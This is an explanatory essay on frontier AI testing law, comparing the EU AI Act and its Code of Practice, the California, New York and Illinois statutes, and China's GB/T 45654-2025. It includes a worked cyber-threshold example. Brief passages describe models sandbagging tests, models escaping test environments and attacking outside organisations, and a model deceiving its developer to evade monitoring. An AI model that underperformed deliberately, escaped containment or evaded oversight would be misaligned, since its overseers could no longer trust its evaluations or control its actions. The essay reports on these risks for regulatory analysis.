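# Process Mandates and Pass-Fail Criteria in Frontier AI Testing Law

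## Two ways for a law to require AI testing

Several governments now require developers to test advanced AI models for danger, but the requirements take two forms. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) require a developer to write down how it assesses severe risks, carry out the assessment and document the findings, but they do not specify what result the tests must show. China's national standard for generative AI services requires that at least 90 percent of the outputs an assessor samples contain none of 31 listed risks. A company breaks the first kind of rule mainly by skipping a step or ignoring its own plan, but it can fail the Chinese standard even if it carries out every step carefully.

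### Frontier models and how people test them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can use it for many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. That definition is too loose for a statute, so legislators set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. California and New York use the same figure. The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is ten times lower, and China's standard has no compute threshold.

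In a model evaluation, someone gives a model tasks, records what it does and judges the results. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mentions three forms in its account of the EU rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score. In red teaming, people try to make the model behave harmfully. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A dangerous capability evaluation uses such methods to find out whether a model is capable of, for example, helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself.

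These evaluations are much harder to score than a test of car brakes. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, says it is reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same standard test as any other brakes, but expects generative models to be far more difficult to test because people use them for so many things. A brake tester drives at a set speed on a set surface, presses the pedal and measures the stopping distance. Brakes have one job, and stopping distance has an agreed unit and measures more or less directly the safety that the test is meant to secure.

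In a test of whether a model can help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, the result depends on how the tester prompts the model. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that slight changes to a prompt change the response, and that a few clever wordings can sometimes get round a developer's safeguards. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the tester failed to draw it out. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Two laboratories that put different effort into elicitation can get different scores from the same model.

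The score also needs a baseline. The Illinois and New York laws exclude from their definition of catastrophic risk any information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how much a model adds to what other sources offer, which may be little even if it answers every question correctly. Testers also score stand-ins for an actual outbreak, such as written answers or laboratory plans, and there is no agreed way to convert a score of 70 percent on a stand-in into a probability of disaster.

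### Three kinds of legal duty

A process mandate is a legal duty to carry out and document steps, such as assessing risks, without a fixed result that the tests must show. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes an everyday example, the food-safety plan required by the rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 for meat and poultry plants. The firm analyses the hazards at every stage of production, using a flow chart. It identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It writes down how and how often it will check each limit, and what it will do when a batch falls outside the limit. It keeps records of all this for the inspectors. The firm needs no approval before it starts, but inspectors can later find that the plan falls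 short of the rule or that the firm shipped contaminated food.

A process mandate can thus produce many numbers, but unlike the next kind of rule, it lets the regulated firm choose them.

A pass-fail criterion is a result, fixed in a law or standard, that a model must reach in a test. The number in it is the pass mark. A limit on a factory's sulfur dioxide emissions has the same structure. The regulator sets the limit, and someone measures whether the emissions from the chimney exceed it. The factory chooses how to meet the limit, for example with a filter or cleaner fuel. The limit depends on a method of measurement, and a pass mark for an AI model likewise means little until one knows who picked the questions, how many there were and who judged the answers.

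An outcome standard is a duty to avoid a bad result, stated without a number or a set test. Drivers, for example, owe other people reasonable care, and a court usually decides what that required after a crash. Such a duty can still change what people do beforehand. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 US National Academies report on safety rules for hazardous industries, gives the example of wet-floor signs. Maintenance staff put them out even where no rule requires them, because someone may have to pay for a fall.

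New York nearly adopted an outcome standard for AI. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two states. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits that prohibition. It still includes a statement of intent that safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care", and the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has a nearly identical statement.

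### Means, ends and the choice between them

Researchers on regulation have compared such rules for decades, mostly in other industries. Coglianese and Lazer sort them by the stage of a firm's work that the government regulates, which can be planning, action or output. A rule requiring a food-safety plan regulates planning, one requiring a type of filter regulates action, and an emissions limit regulates output. Coglianese and Lazer call rules on planning "management-based regulation", a term common in writing on AI law.

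The National Academies classify rules on a grid with two dimensions. The first is whether a rule requires a means or an end. The second is whether it targets a single contributor to a problem (micro) or directs the firm's attention to the problem as a whole (macro). An order to build a pipeline from a certain grade of steel is micro-means. A pass-fail criterion is micro-ends because it requires a result on one measured contributor to harm. A process mandate is macro-means because it requires the firm to analyse, plan and review with the whole danger in mind. An outcome standard is macro-ends.

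Common labels do not match these categories. Some professionals call emissions limits "performance-based", while others use the term for safety-management programmes, so a drafter who borrows a clause with that label should check which kind of duty it creates.

Each of these designs has a known weakness. Micro-ends rules depend on measurements that can be expensive or too unreliable to prove compliance. Macro-means rules require a regulator with enough expertise to judge each firm's plan and how the firm carries it out. Macro-ends rules rely on penalties after harm occurs, which a firm may disregard because it thinks an accident is unlikely or expects bankruptcy to limit what it owes. The National Academies note that such penalties can be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

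Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on two variables. The first is how easily the government can measure the harmful output, or a proxy that tracks it well. If measurement is easy, the government can limit the output. The second is how much firms differ from each other and change over time. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe a technology. The case for a process mandate is strongest where outputs are hard to measure and firms vary, because the other two options work badly there.

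When applied to AI, this scheme seems to explain much of the split between China and the West by which harms each worries about most, more than by regulatory taste. An assessor can read a model's output and decide whether it is obscene or defamatory, though people will disagree about borderline cases. A model's contribution to some future attack can't be judged this way, and both developers and attackers keep changing their methods. A government that cares most about content can therefore use a pass mark with tolerable drawbacks, while one that cares most about catastrophe has, for now, few measurements on which it could safely base one.

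That is an argument for process mandates by elimination, and Coglianese and Lazer qualify it. They say the benefits are only potential until the regulator gets firms to plan with the public's interests in mind and then carry out their plans. Massachusetts once required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. The newer AI statutes are stricter. New York and Illinois require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which contains its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks.

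### The rules side by side

The EU AI Act binds every provider it covers, but it is vague about method. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, supplies the method. Signing is voluntary, but CSET explains that companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those following the Code comply with the Act. Under the Code, each developer defines its own risk tiers, which are levels of model capability that trigger set safeguards, before it has to decide whether to release a model.

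In the United States, California's law came first, taking effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with a law that takes effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three statutes are now similar enough to work as a national standard in practice, since the large developers operate in all three states.

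China's rule is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025. A standards seller's catalogue lists it as "recommended", a label that probably understates its weight. The standard's introduction lists support for filing, the registration with the authorities that public generative AI services need, as one of its uses.

| Instrument | Legal force | Date in force | Who is covered | Who sets the limit |
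|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law | 2 August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models | For the systemic-risk duties, providers of models above 10²⁵ training operations | The Act contains no test limit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; regulators presume that those who follow it comply with the Act | Released 10 July 2025 | For the safety chapter, signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, through its risk tiers |
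| California SB 53 | Binding state law | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | 1 January 2027 | As in California | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding state law | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California | The developer |
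| China GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended national standard that supports filing | 1 November 2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public, whatever the model's size | The standard |

The United Kingdom does not appear to have a frontier AI statute as of December 2026.

### Mixed methods and different harms

The last column makes the contrast look sharper than it is, because China's standard contains many process duties. Providers must monitor what users type into the model, keep emergency measures ready, train and examine the people who label data, and have a mechanism for repeating the safety assessment after important updates. The standard also has some micro-means rules, such as a requirement to keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it for users.

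The Western rules contain something like a pass mark. Under the Code, a developer has to define measurable risk tiers in advance and is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, so the thresholds in a published framework bind the company that wrote them. The company can change those thresholds, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

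The state laws contain several figures, but none is a pass mark. The thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue determine who is covered, while those of 50 people and $1 billion define what counts as a catastrophe.

Mixtures like these are normal. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* reports that pipeline and offshore regulators in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway all use the four designs together. It also reports that rules requiring a management system usually come with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk.

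The state laws and the EU Code also have developers test for different risks. In New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the California law lists the scale of harm and the conduct as alternatives, but the New York and Illinois texts require both. The EU Code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation. Developers are also expected to look for other systemic risks to public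 health, safety and fundamental rights.

The 31 risks behind the Chinese pass mark mostly concern what a model writes or shows. Eight involve what the standard calls socialist core values, ranging from inciting the subversion of state power to pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the rest are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The list shares some Western concerns, including the promotion of terrorism and danger to a person's health. But it omits weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model could reach 90 percent without anyone checking whether it can help build a biological weapon. A developer could likewise work through the EU's four specified risks without counting how often its model defames people.

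## Meeting the EU rule: from a written framework to a release decision

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties for developers of models with systemic risk in less than a page, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing such as red teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Roughly, a systemic risk is one that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

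Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request), a developer may rely on a code of practice to show that it has met these duties. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The existing Code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

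The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The presumption of compliance that CSET describes is therefore weaker than a formal presumption, which Article 55 attaches only to harmonised standards. The AI Office could in principle find that a company followed every measure in the Code and still broke the Act.

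### Writing the framework

The safety chapter consists of ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, which consists largely of decisions about models it doesn't have yet. The framework lists the trigger points, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development, at which the company will run quick evaluations before the full assessment. It also sets out the risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would require, who in the company is responsible for what, and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to release.

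The framework must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the developer gives its assumptions. The AI Office can then compare the estimate with the developer's planned safeguards and see whether they are likely to be ready in time.

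The Code calls a framework "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy, but the Code does not require the Office's approval before release. In the table below, "release" means placing the model on the EU market.

| Task | Time limit in the Code |
|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
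| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate or that the company is not following it |
| Give evaluators enough time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods (an example, not a fixed minimum) |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
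| Update the model report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |

### Identifying the risks

Before release, the developer runs the Code's full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. Under Measure 2.1, the developer first compiles a list of risks in two ways.

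Every developer's list includes four risks. Three resemble those in the US state laws: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large-scale cyberattacks (which the Code calls cyber offence); and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means using the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

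The developer also has to look for risks beyond the fixed list. It considers examples such as major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power, and decides which are systemic for its model. This search is much harder to check than the fixed list, because an assessor can see at once that a developer left out cyber offence but has to argue that it should have included, say, a risk to public mental health.

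Measure 2.2 requires scenarios of how the model might cause the harm for every risk on the final list. A cyber scenario might involve a small criminal group using the model to break into a hospital network. The scenario determines which attackers the evaluators later have to imitate.

### Evaluating the model and estimating the risk

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. The developer can choose among question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations, but must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

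An appendix sets quality standards for this work in more detail than Article 55 does. The results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators must be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the attackers in the scenario. If the criminal group in the hospital example could fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, the evaluators have to do the same. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. The company gives them suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability.

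In addition to the company's own staff, the Code requires qualified outside evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of the developer. One of two exceptions applies when a developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The developer may then go ahead, but must count the missing outside check as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

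The other exception applies to a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and if the developer foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no other reason to think the risk is greater. This is a sensible way to avoid testing a minor variant from scratch, but some reference models have never gone through the Code's assessment. For those models, the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable.

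Next the developer has to use its test results to estimate the risk. Under Measure 3.3 it models how the harm could happen, and under Measure 3.4 it estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a matrix of percentages and damage in euros. It can also be purely qualitative. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores, and "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" as an example of an acceptable matrix.

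A developer could therefore run hundreds of carefully scored tasks and summarize the results in one word. A number would look stricter but might be worse, because without an agreed way to turn scores into probabilities, a figure such as 0.3 percent could make a guess look like a measurement. The drawback of allowing words is that two companies can both write "moderate" and mean quite different things.

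### Setting the limit

Measure 4.1 is the part of the Code closest to a pass-fail criterion. The developer must define risk tiers for each risk it has identified, except that outside the four fixed risks it may use another kind of criterion where tiers aren't suitable. It defines the tiers by what the model can do and may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them.

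The glossary does not define "measurable". A criterion such as "completes 60 percent of a named set of tasks" clearly qualifies, but "gives significant help to a novice" qualifies only once the developer has explained how it would measure the help and how much help counts as significant.

The unreached tier presumably exists because, if a model had already passed the top tier, further gains in ability would trigger nothing under the framework. The developer has to describe the next tier and its safeguards before its models reach it.

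Reaching a tier does not automatically block a release. The developer must separately describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It could decide, for example, that a model in its third cyber tier is acceptable only with strict access controls. It must also justify how this method "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. "Ensures" is a demanding standard, so a company that sets a limit of 60 percent should be able to explain why it did not choose 50.

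The developer then adds a safety margin. It has to allow for the possibility that the evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability, that the model may improve after the assessment (for instance, when users connect it to better tools), and that attackers might find a way round the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size or form.

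### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer tests its model's hacking ability on 100 tasks. The developer's framework sets the limit of the current cyber tier at 60 percent. Above that limit, the developer considers the risk unacceptable unless it adds further safeguards. It keeps a margin of 15 percentage points, so its working limit is 60 − 15 = 45 percent.

The model completes 48 of the 100 tasks. This score is 12 points below the tier limit but 3 points above the working limit, so the developer cannot currently find the cyber risk acceptable.

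Whether a 15-point margin is reasonable depends partly on sampling error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the hacking that matters, and success on one does not affect the others, a score near 45 percent has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 points. The usual 95 percent range extends about twice that on either side, so chance alone can account for 10 points. That leaves 5 points for weak elicitation, later improvements and failing safeguards. Those 5 points would be too few if another laboratory later gave the same model better tools and it completed eight more tasks.

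The developer now holds back the release and adds safeguards. It might install a filter that blocks requests for attack code and restrict the most capable version to customers it has checked. It then repeats the assessment, starting with risk identification. This time the evaluators also attack the safeguards. If they complete only 30 tasks through the filter, the result is below 45 percent, and the developer can find the cyber risk acceptable, provided that its framework counts safeguards in this way.

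The filter leaves the model as capable as before, so someone who stole the model and removed the filter would have the version that scored 48 percent. The Code therefore also requires the developer to protect the model against theft and to report the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out.

With a margin of 10 points instead of 15, the working limit would have been 50 percent and the model would have passed the first time. The Code does not specify a margin. But even without a pass mark, an official at the AI Office who did the calculation above could object that 10 points cover only chance, while the Code requires the developer to consider weak elicitation and failing safeguards too.

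### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, so it could have to stop training or internal use as well as sales. If it has not found the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before it proceeds. The options include withholding the model, restricting access to it, or recalling it if it is already on the market. The signatory also adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

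So the EU procedure ends in a pass-fail decision, but the developer sets the limit, runs most of the tests, judges the result and decides whether to release the model. In the example, a company that released the model at 48 percent without further safeguards would have broken its own rule and its promise under the Code, but it would have broken neither if it had set its limit at 80 percent and could justify that limit.

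An assessor can check from the documents alone whether the developer covered all four fixed risks, defined an unreached tier for each, stated a margin and stayed under its own limit. Deciding whether the limit was a good one is harder and requires judgement. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of the assessment, which gives the assessor grounds to object to a convenient limit or weak elicitation but no number to compare either with.

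### The model report

The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office in the model report. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the developer built the model, how it expects people to use it, and how it intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and to explain how it reached its release decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The developer must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. In the invented example, one such condition might be a new tool that lets the model complete more than 45 of the tasks despite the filter. If a listed condition occurs, the developer must update the report.

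Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of humans. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Random samples are a good safeguard against cherry-picked examples, but five are too few to check a score. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, five samples would contain no failures 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

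The AI Office gets this report by the day of release. It can object afterwards, but the Code gives it no period in which to stop a launch. The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

### How Article 9 differs

Article 9 of the same Act is more explicit about testing. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires these systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their intended purpose.

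The Act does not set the thresholds here either. A provider of recruitment software would choose its own acceptable error rate, and Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. Article 9 is therefore a process mandate too, but a stricter one, because the provider must set a threshold, expressed as a probability, before testing.

The Code has no equally clear rule about the order. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and the four-week deadline for its first framework will often fall before the final tests. The developer can still revise a tier after seeing a score, as long as it explains the change in a changelog and sends the AI Office the new version. An assessor should compare the date of the last change to a tier with the date of the evaluation.

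The phrase "intended purpose" probably explains part of the difference. Recruitment software has an intended purpose, so its provider can define an error and count how often one occurs. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the harms in the Code mostly come from uses the developer never intended.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It prefers to use what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office talks with a developer about its practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists stronger measures for when these dialogues are not enough. The AI Office can demand information, request access to a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent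 of global annual turnover.

Regulators' access to models matters most when a rule lets developers assess their own work. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if a company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Detailed rules for these evaluations and for proceedings that can end in a fine took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an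 evaluation "is finable on its own". Before these powers existed, the EU had to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June.

By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

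Two incidents from the summer have become the main test of the rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. The requests concern steps and precautions, as one would expect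 from a regulator enforcing a process mandate.

Some headlines in October described the requests as an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that a Commission spokesperson had replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. At that point, the Commission had not opened the planned formal investigations or found that either company had broken the Act.

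The AI Office has limited staff for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to judge frameworks and model reports in which each company has chosen its own tiers, tests and margins.

### The dispute over research

The Commission may also face a legal obstacle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 2(8) also puts such models outside the Act. Because both incidents happened during testing, some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them. The question also arises for Google, which said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during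 a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives that view some support. It requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and the reference to development would have little effect if every unreleased model were exempt. The exemption covers only the period before release, so it also seems weaker for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it. It could therefore matter a good deal whether each test took place before or after the model's release.

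The Code does not settle the matter, though OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its opening principles call for risk assessment during development "before and after" a model reaches the market, and Measure 4.2 applies to the decision to continue development. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, including the one that excludes research models. A company could therefore argue that its promises under the Code start no earlier than its duties under the Act. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could examine the decision to release a model but would have much less power over the earlier tests, where these incidents occurred.

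## Meeting the US state laws: published frameworks without a fixed test result

California's SB 53 leaves less room than the EU's law to argue that tests before release fall outside the rules. It defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and a large developer's framework has to cover models that only its own staff use. However, SB 53 requires much less on testing than the EU Code does. A large developer must publish and follow rules for dealing with catastrophic risk, but it decides almost everything in them.

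### Section 22757.12 as a compliance list

The main duties in California's law are in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Most apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | When | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | At all times | The rules it sets itself on each of ten topics |
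| Review the framework | At least once a year | Whether to change anything |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Within 30 days of the change | What to change and why |
| Publish a transparency report with summaries of the risk assessments and their results | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Which tests to run and how much detail to give |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The schedule |
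| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework | At all times | Nothing |
| Describe and justify any redactions, and keep the unredacted information | For five years | What to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety |

Four of the framework's ten topics directly concern testing. The developer describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. The other six topics are the developer's use of national and international standards, updates to the framework, protection of unreleased models from theft, incident response, internal governance and risk from internal use.

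The transparency report can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers already usually publish with a new model. A large developer's report must also state how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

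Someone checking compliance can do much of the work from public documents. The most useful step is probably to list every test and review that the developer promises in its framework and look for each one in the report. A test missing from the report doesn't prove a breach, because the report need only contain summaries, but it is worth asking the developer about.

The 30-day deadline for publishing changes to the framework runs from the change itself, so a developer could raise a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish the new text up to 30 days later. The report on release day must still summarize assessments made under the framework, and a developer that let readers assume the old threshold applied would risk making a misleading statement.

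The next section of the law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape from a test environment like the one OpenAI disclosed in July would probably not qualify on that ground. It could qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get round monitoring, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and this had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

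### No required test, threshold or release ban

SB 53 does not name a benchmark, require red teaming or set a standard for elicitation. The EU Code does require "state of the art" evaluations by people as skilled as the attackers they imitate. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses its thresholds, and a short set of multiple-choice questions could be enough if that is what the developer's framework describes.

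The law also does not set a threshold or require a measurable one. A threshold such as "The model gives significant help to someone planning a serious cyberattack" would satisfy it.

SB 53 also does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that crosses the developer's own threshold. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but the law does not require any particular decision. A developer could find that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, publish a summary of the finding and release the model without breaching SB 53, unless its own framework prohibited the release. The developer could still face a negligence claim if someone were hurt, since SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

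New York and Illinois require a large developer, before it develops or releases a frontier model, to file a disclosure statement listing its corporate names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. Neither requirement depends on test results. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

### The duty to follow one's own text

The law has force because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. In the worked example for the EU Code, a model completed 48 of 100 hacking tasks against a working limit of 45. Suppose the developer had promised in its Californian framework not to release a model that scored above 45 without further safeguards. Releasing this model without them would be a breach, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

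A rival's framework might promise only that senior staff will review the results and apply "appropriate" safeguards. The rival could then release a model with the same score and no new safeguards without committing a breach, as long as the staff held the review, judged the existing safeguards appropriate and reported the result honestly. A vague promise is therefore legally safer than a precise one, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks even though the law is meant to improve safety planning.

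A framework that described no thresholds would not be a "compliant document", and failing to publish a compliant document is a violation. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. A company that uses one framework in every state has to meet the New York wording. New York's regulator can also make rules to implement the law. It could probably define how much detail is enough, but a pass mark would be hard to justify as implementation because the law contains none.

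Developers that signed the EU Code already have to write measurable risk tiers. They can give those tiers to the AI Office and publish a looser framework in California, but a wide gap between the two documents might help a prosecutor argue that the public one was misleading.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applies to each violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3 percent. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes a false report breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Critics have already alleged breaches of SB 53, but only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

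Much of the evidence will be inside the company, so SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. This channel is already in the California text, although Davis Wright Tremaine treats it as an Illinois addition.

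### The exception for good-faith statements

The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company announces that outside experts tested its model without safeguards, and later learns that a filter was running throughout the tests. If the evaluation team had confirmed the set-up in writing, the company has a good defence. If nobody had checked, the company may have been sincere, but it would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable.

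The exception covers only a developer's statements. A company that wrongly but sincerely believed it had followed its framework may be excused for saying so, but it has still failed to follow the framework. A compliance team should therefore keep evidence that staff carried out each promised step, and a record of the information the company relied on when it made each public claim.

New York and Illinois have the same exception, and most of their other provisions also come from California. The main differences are these:

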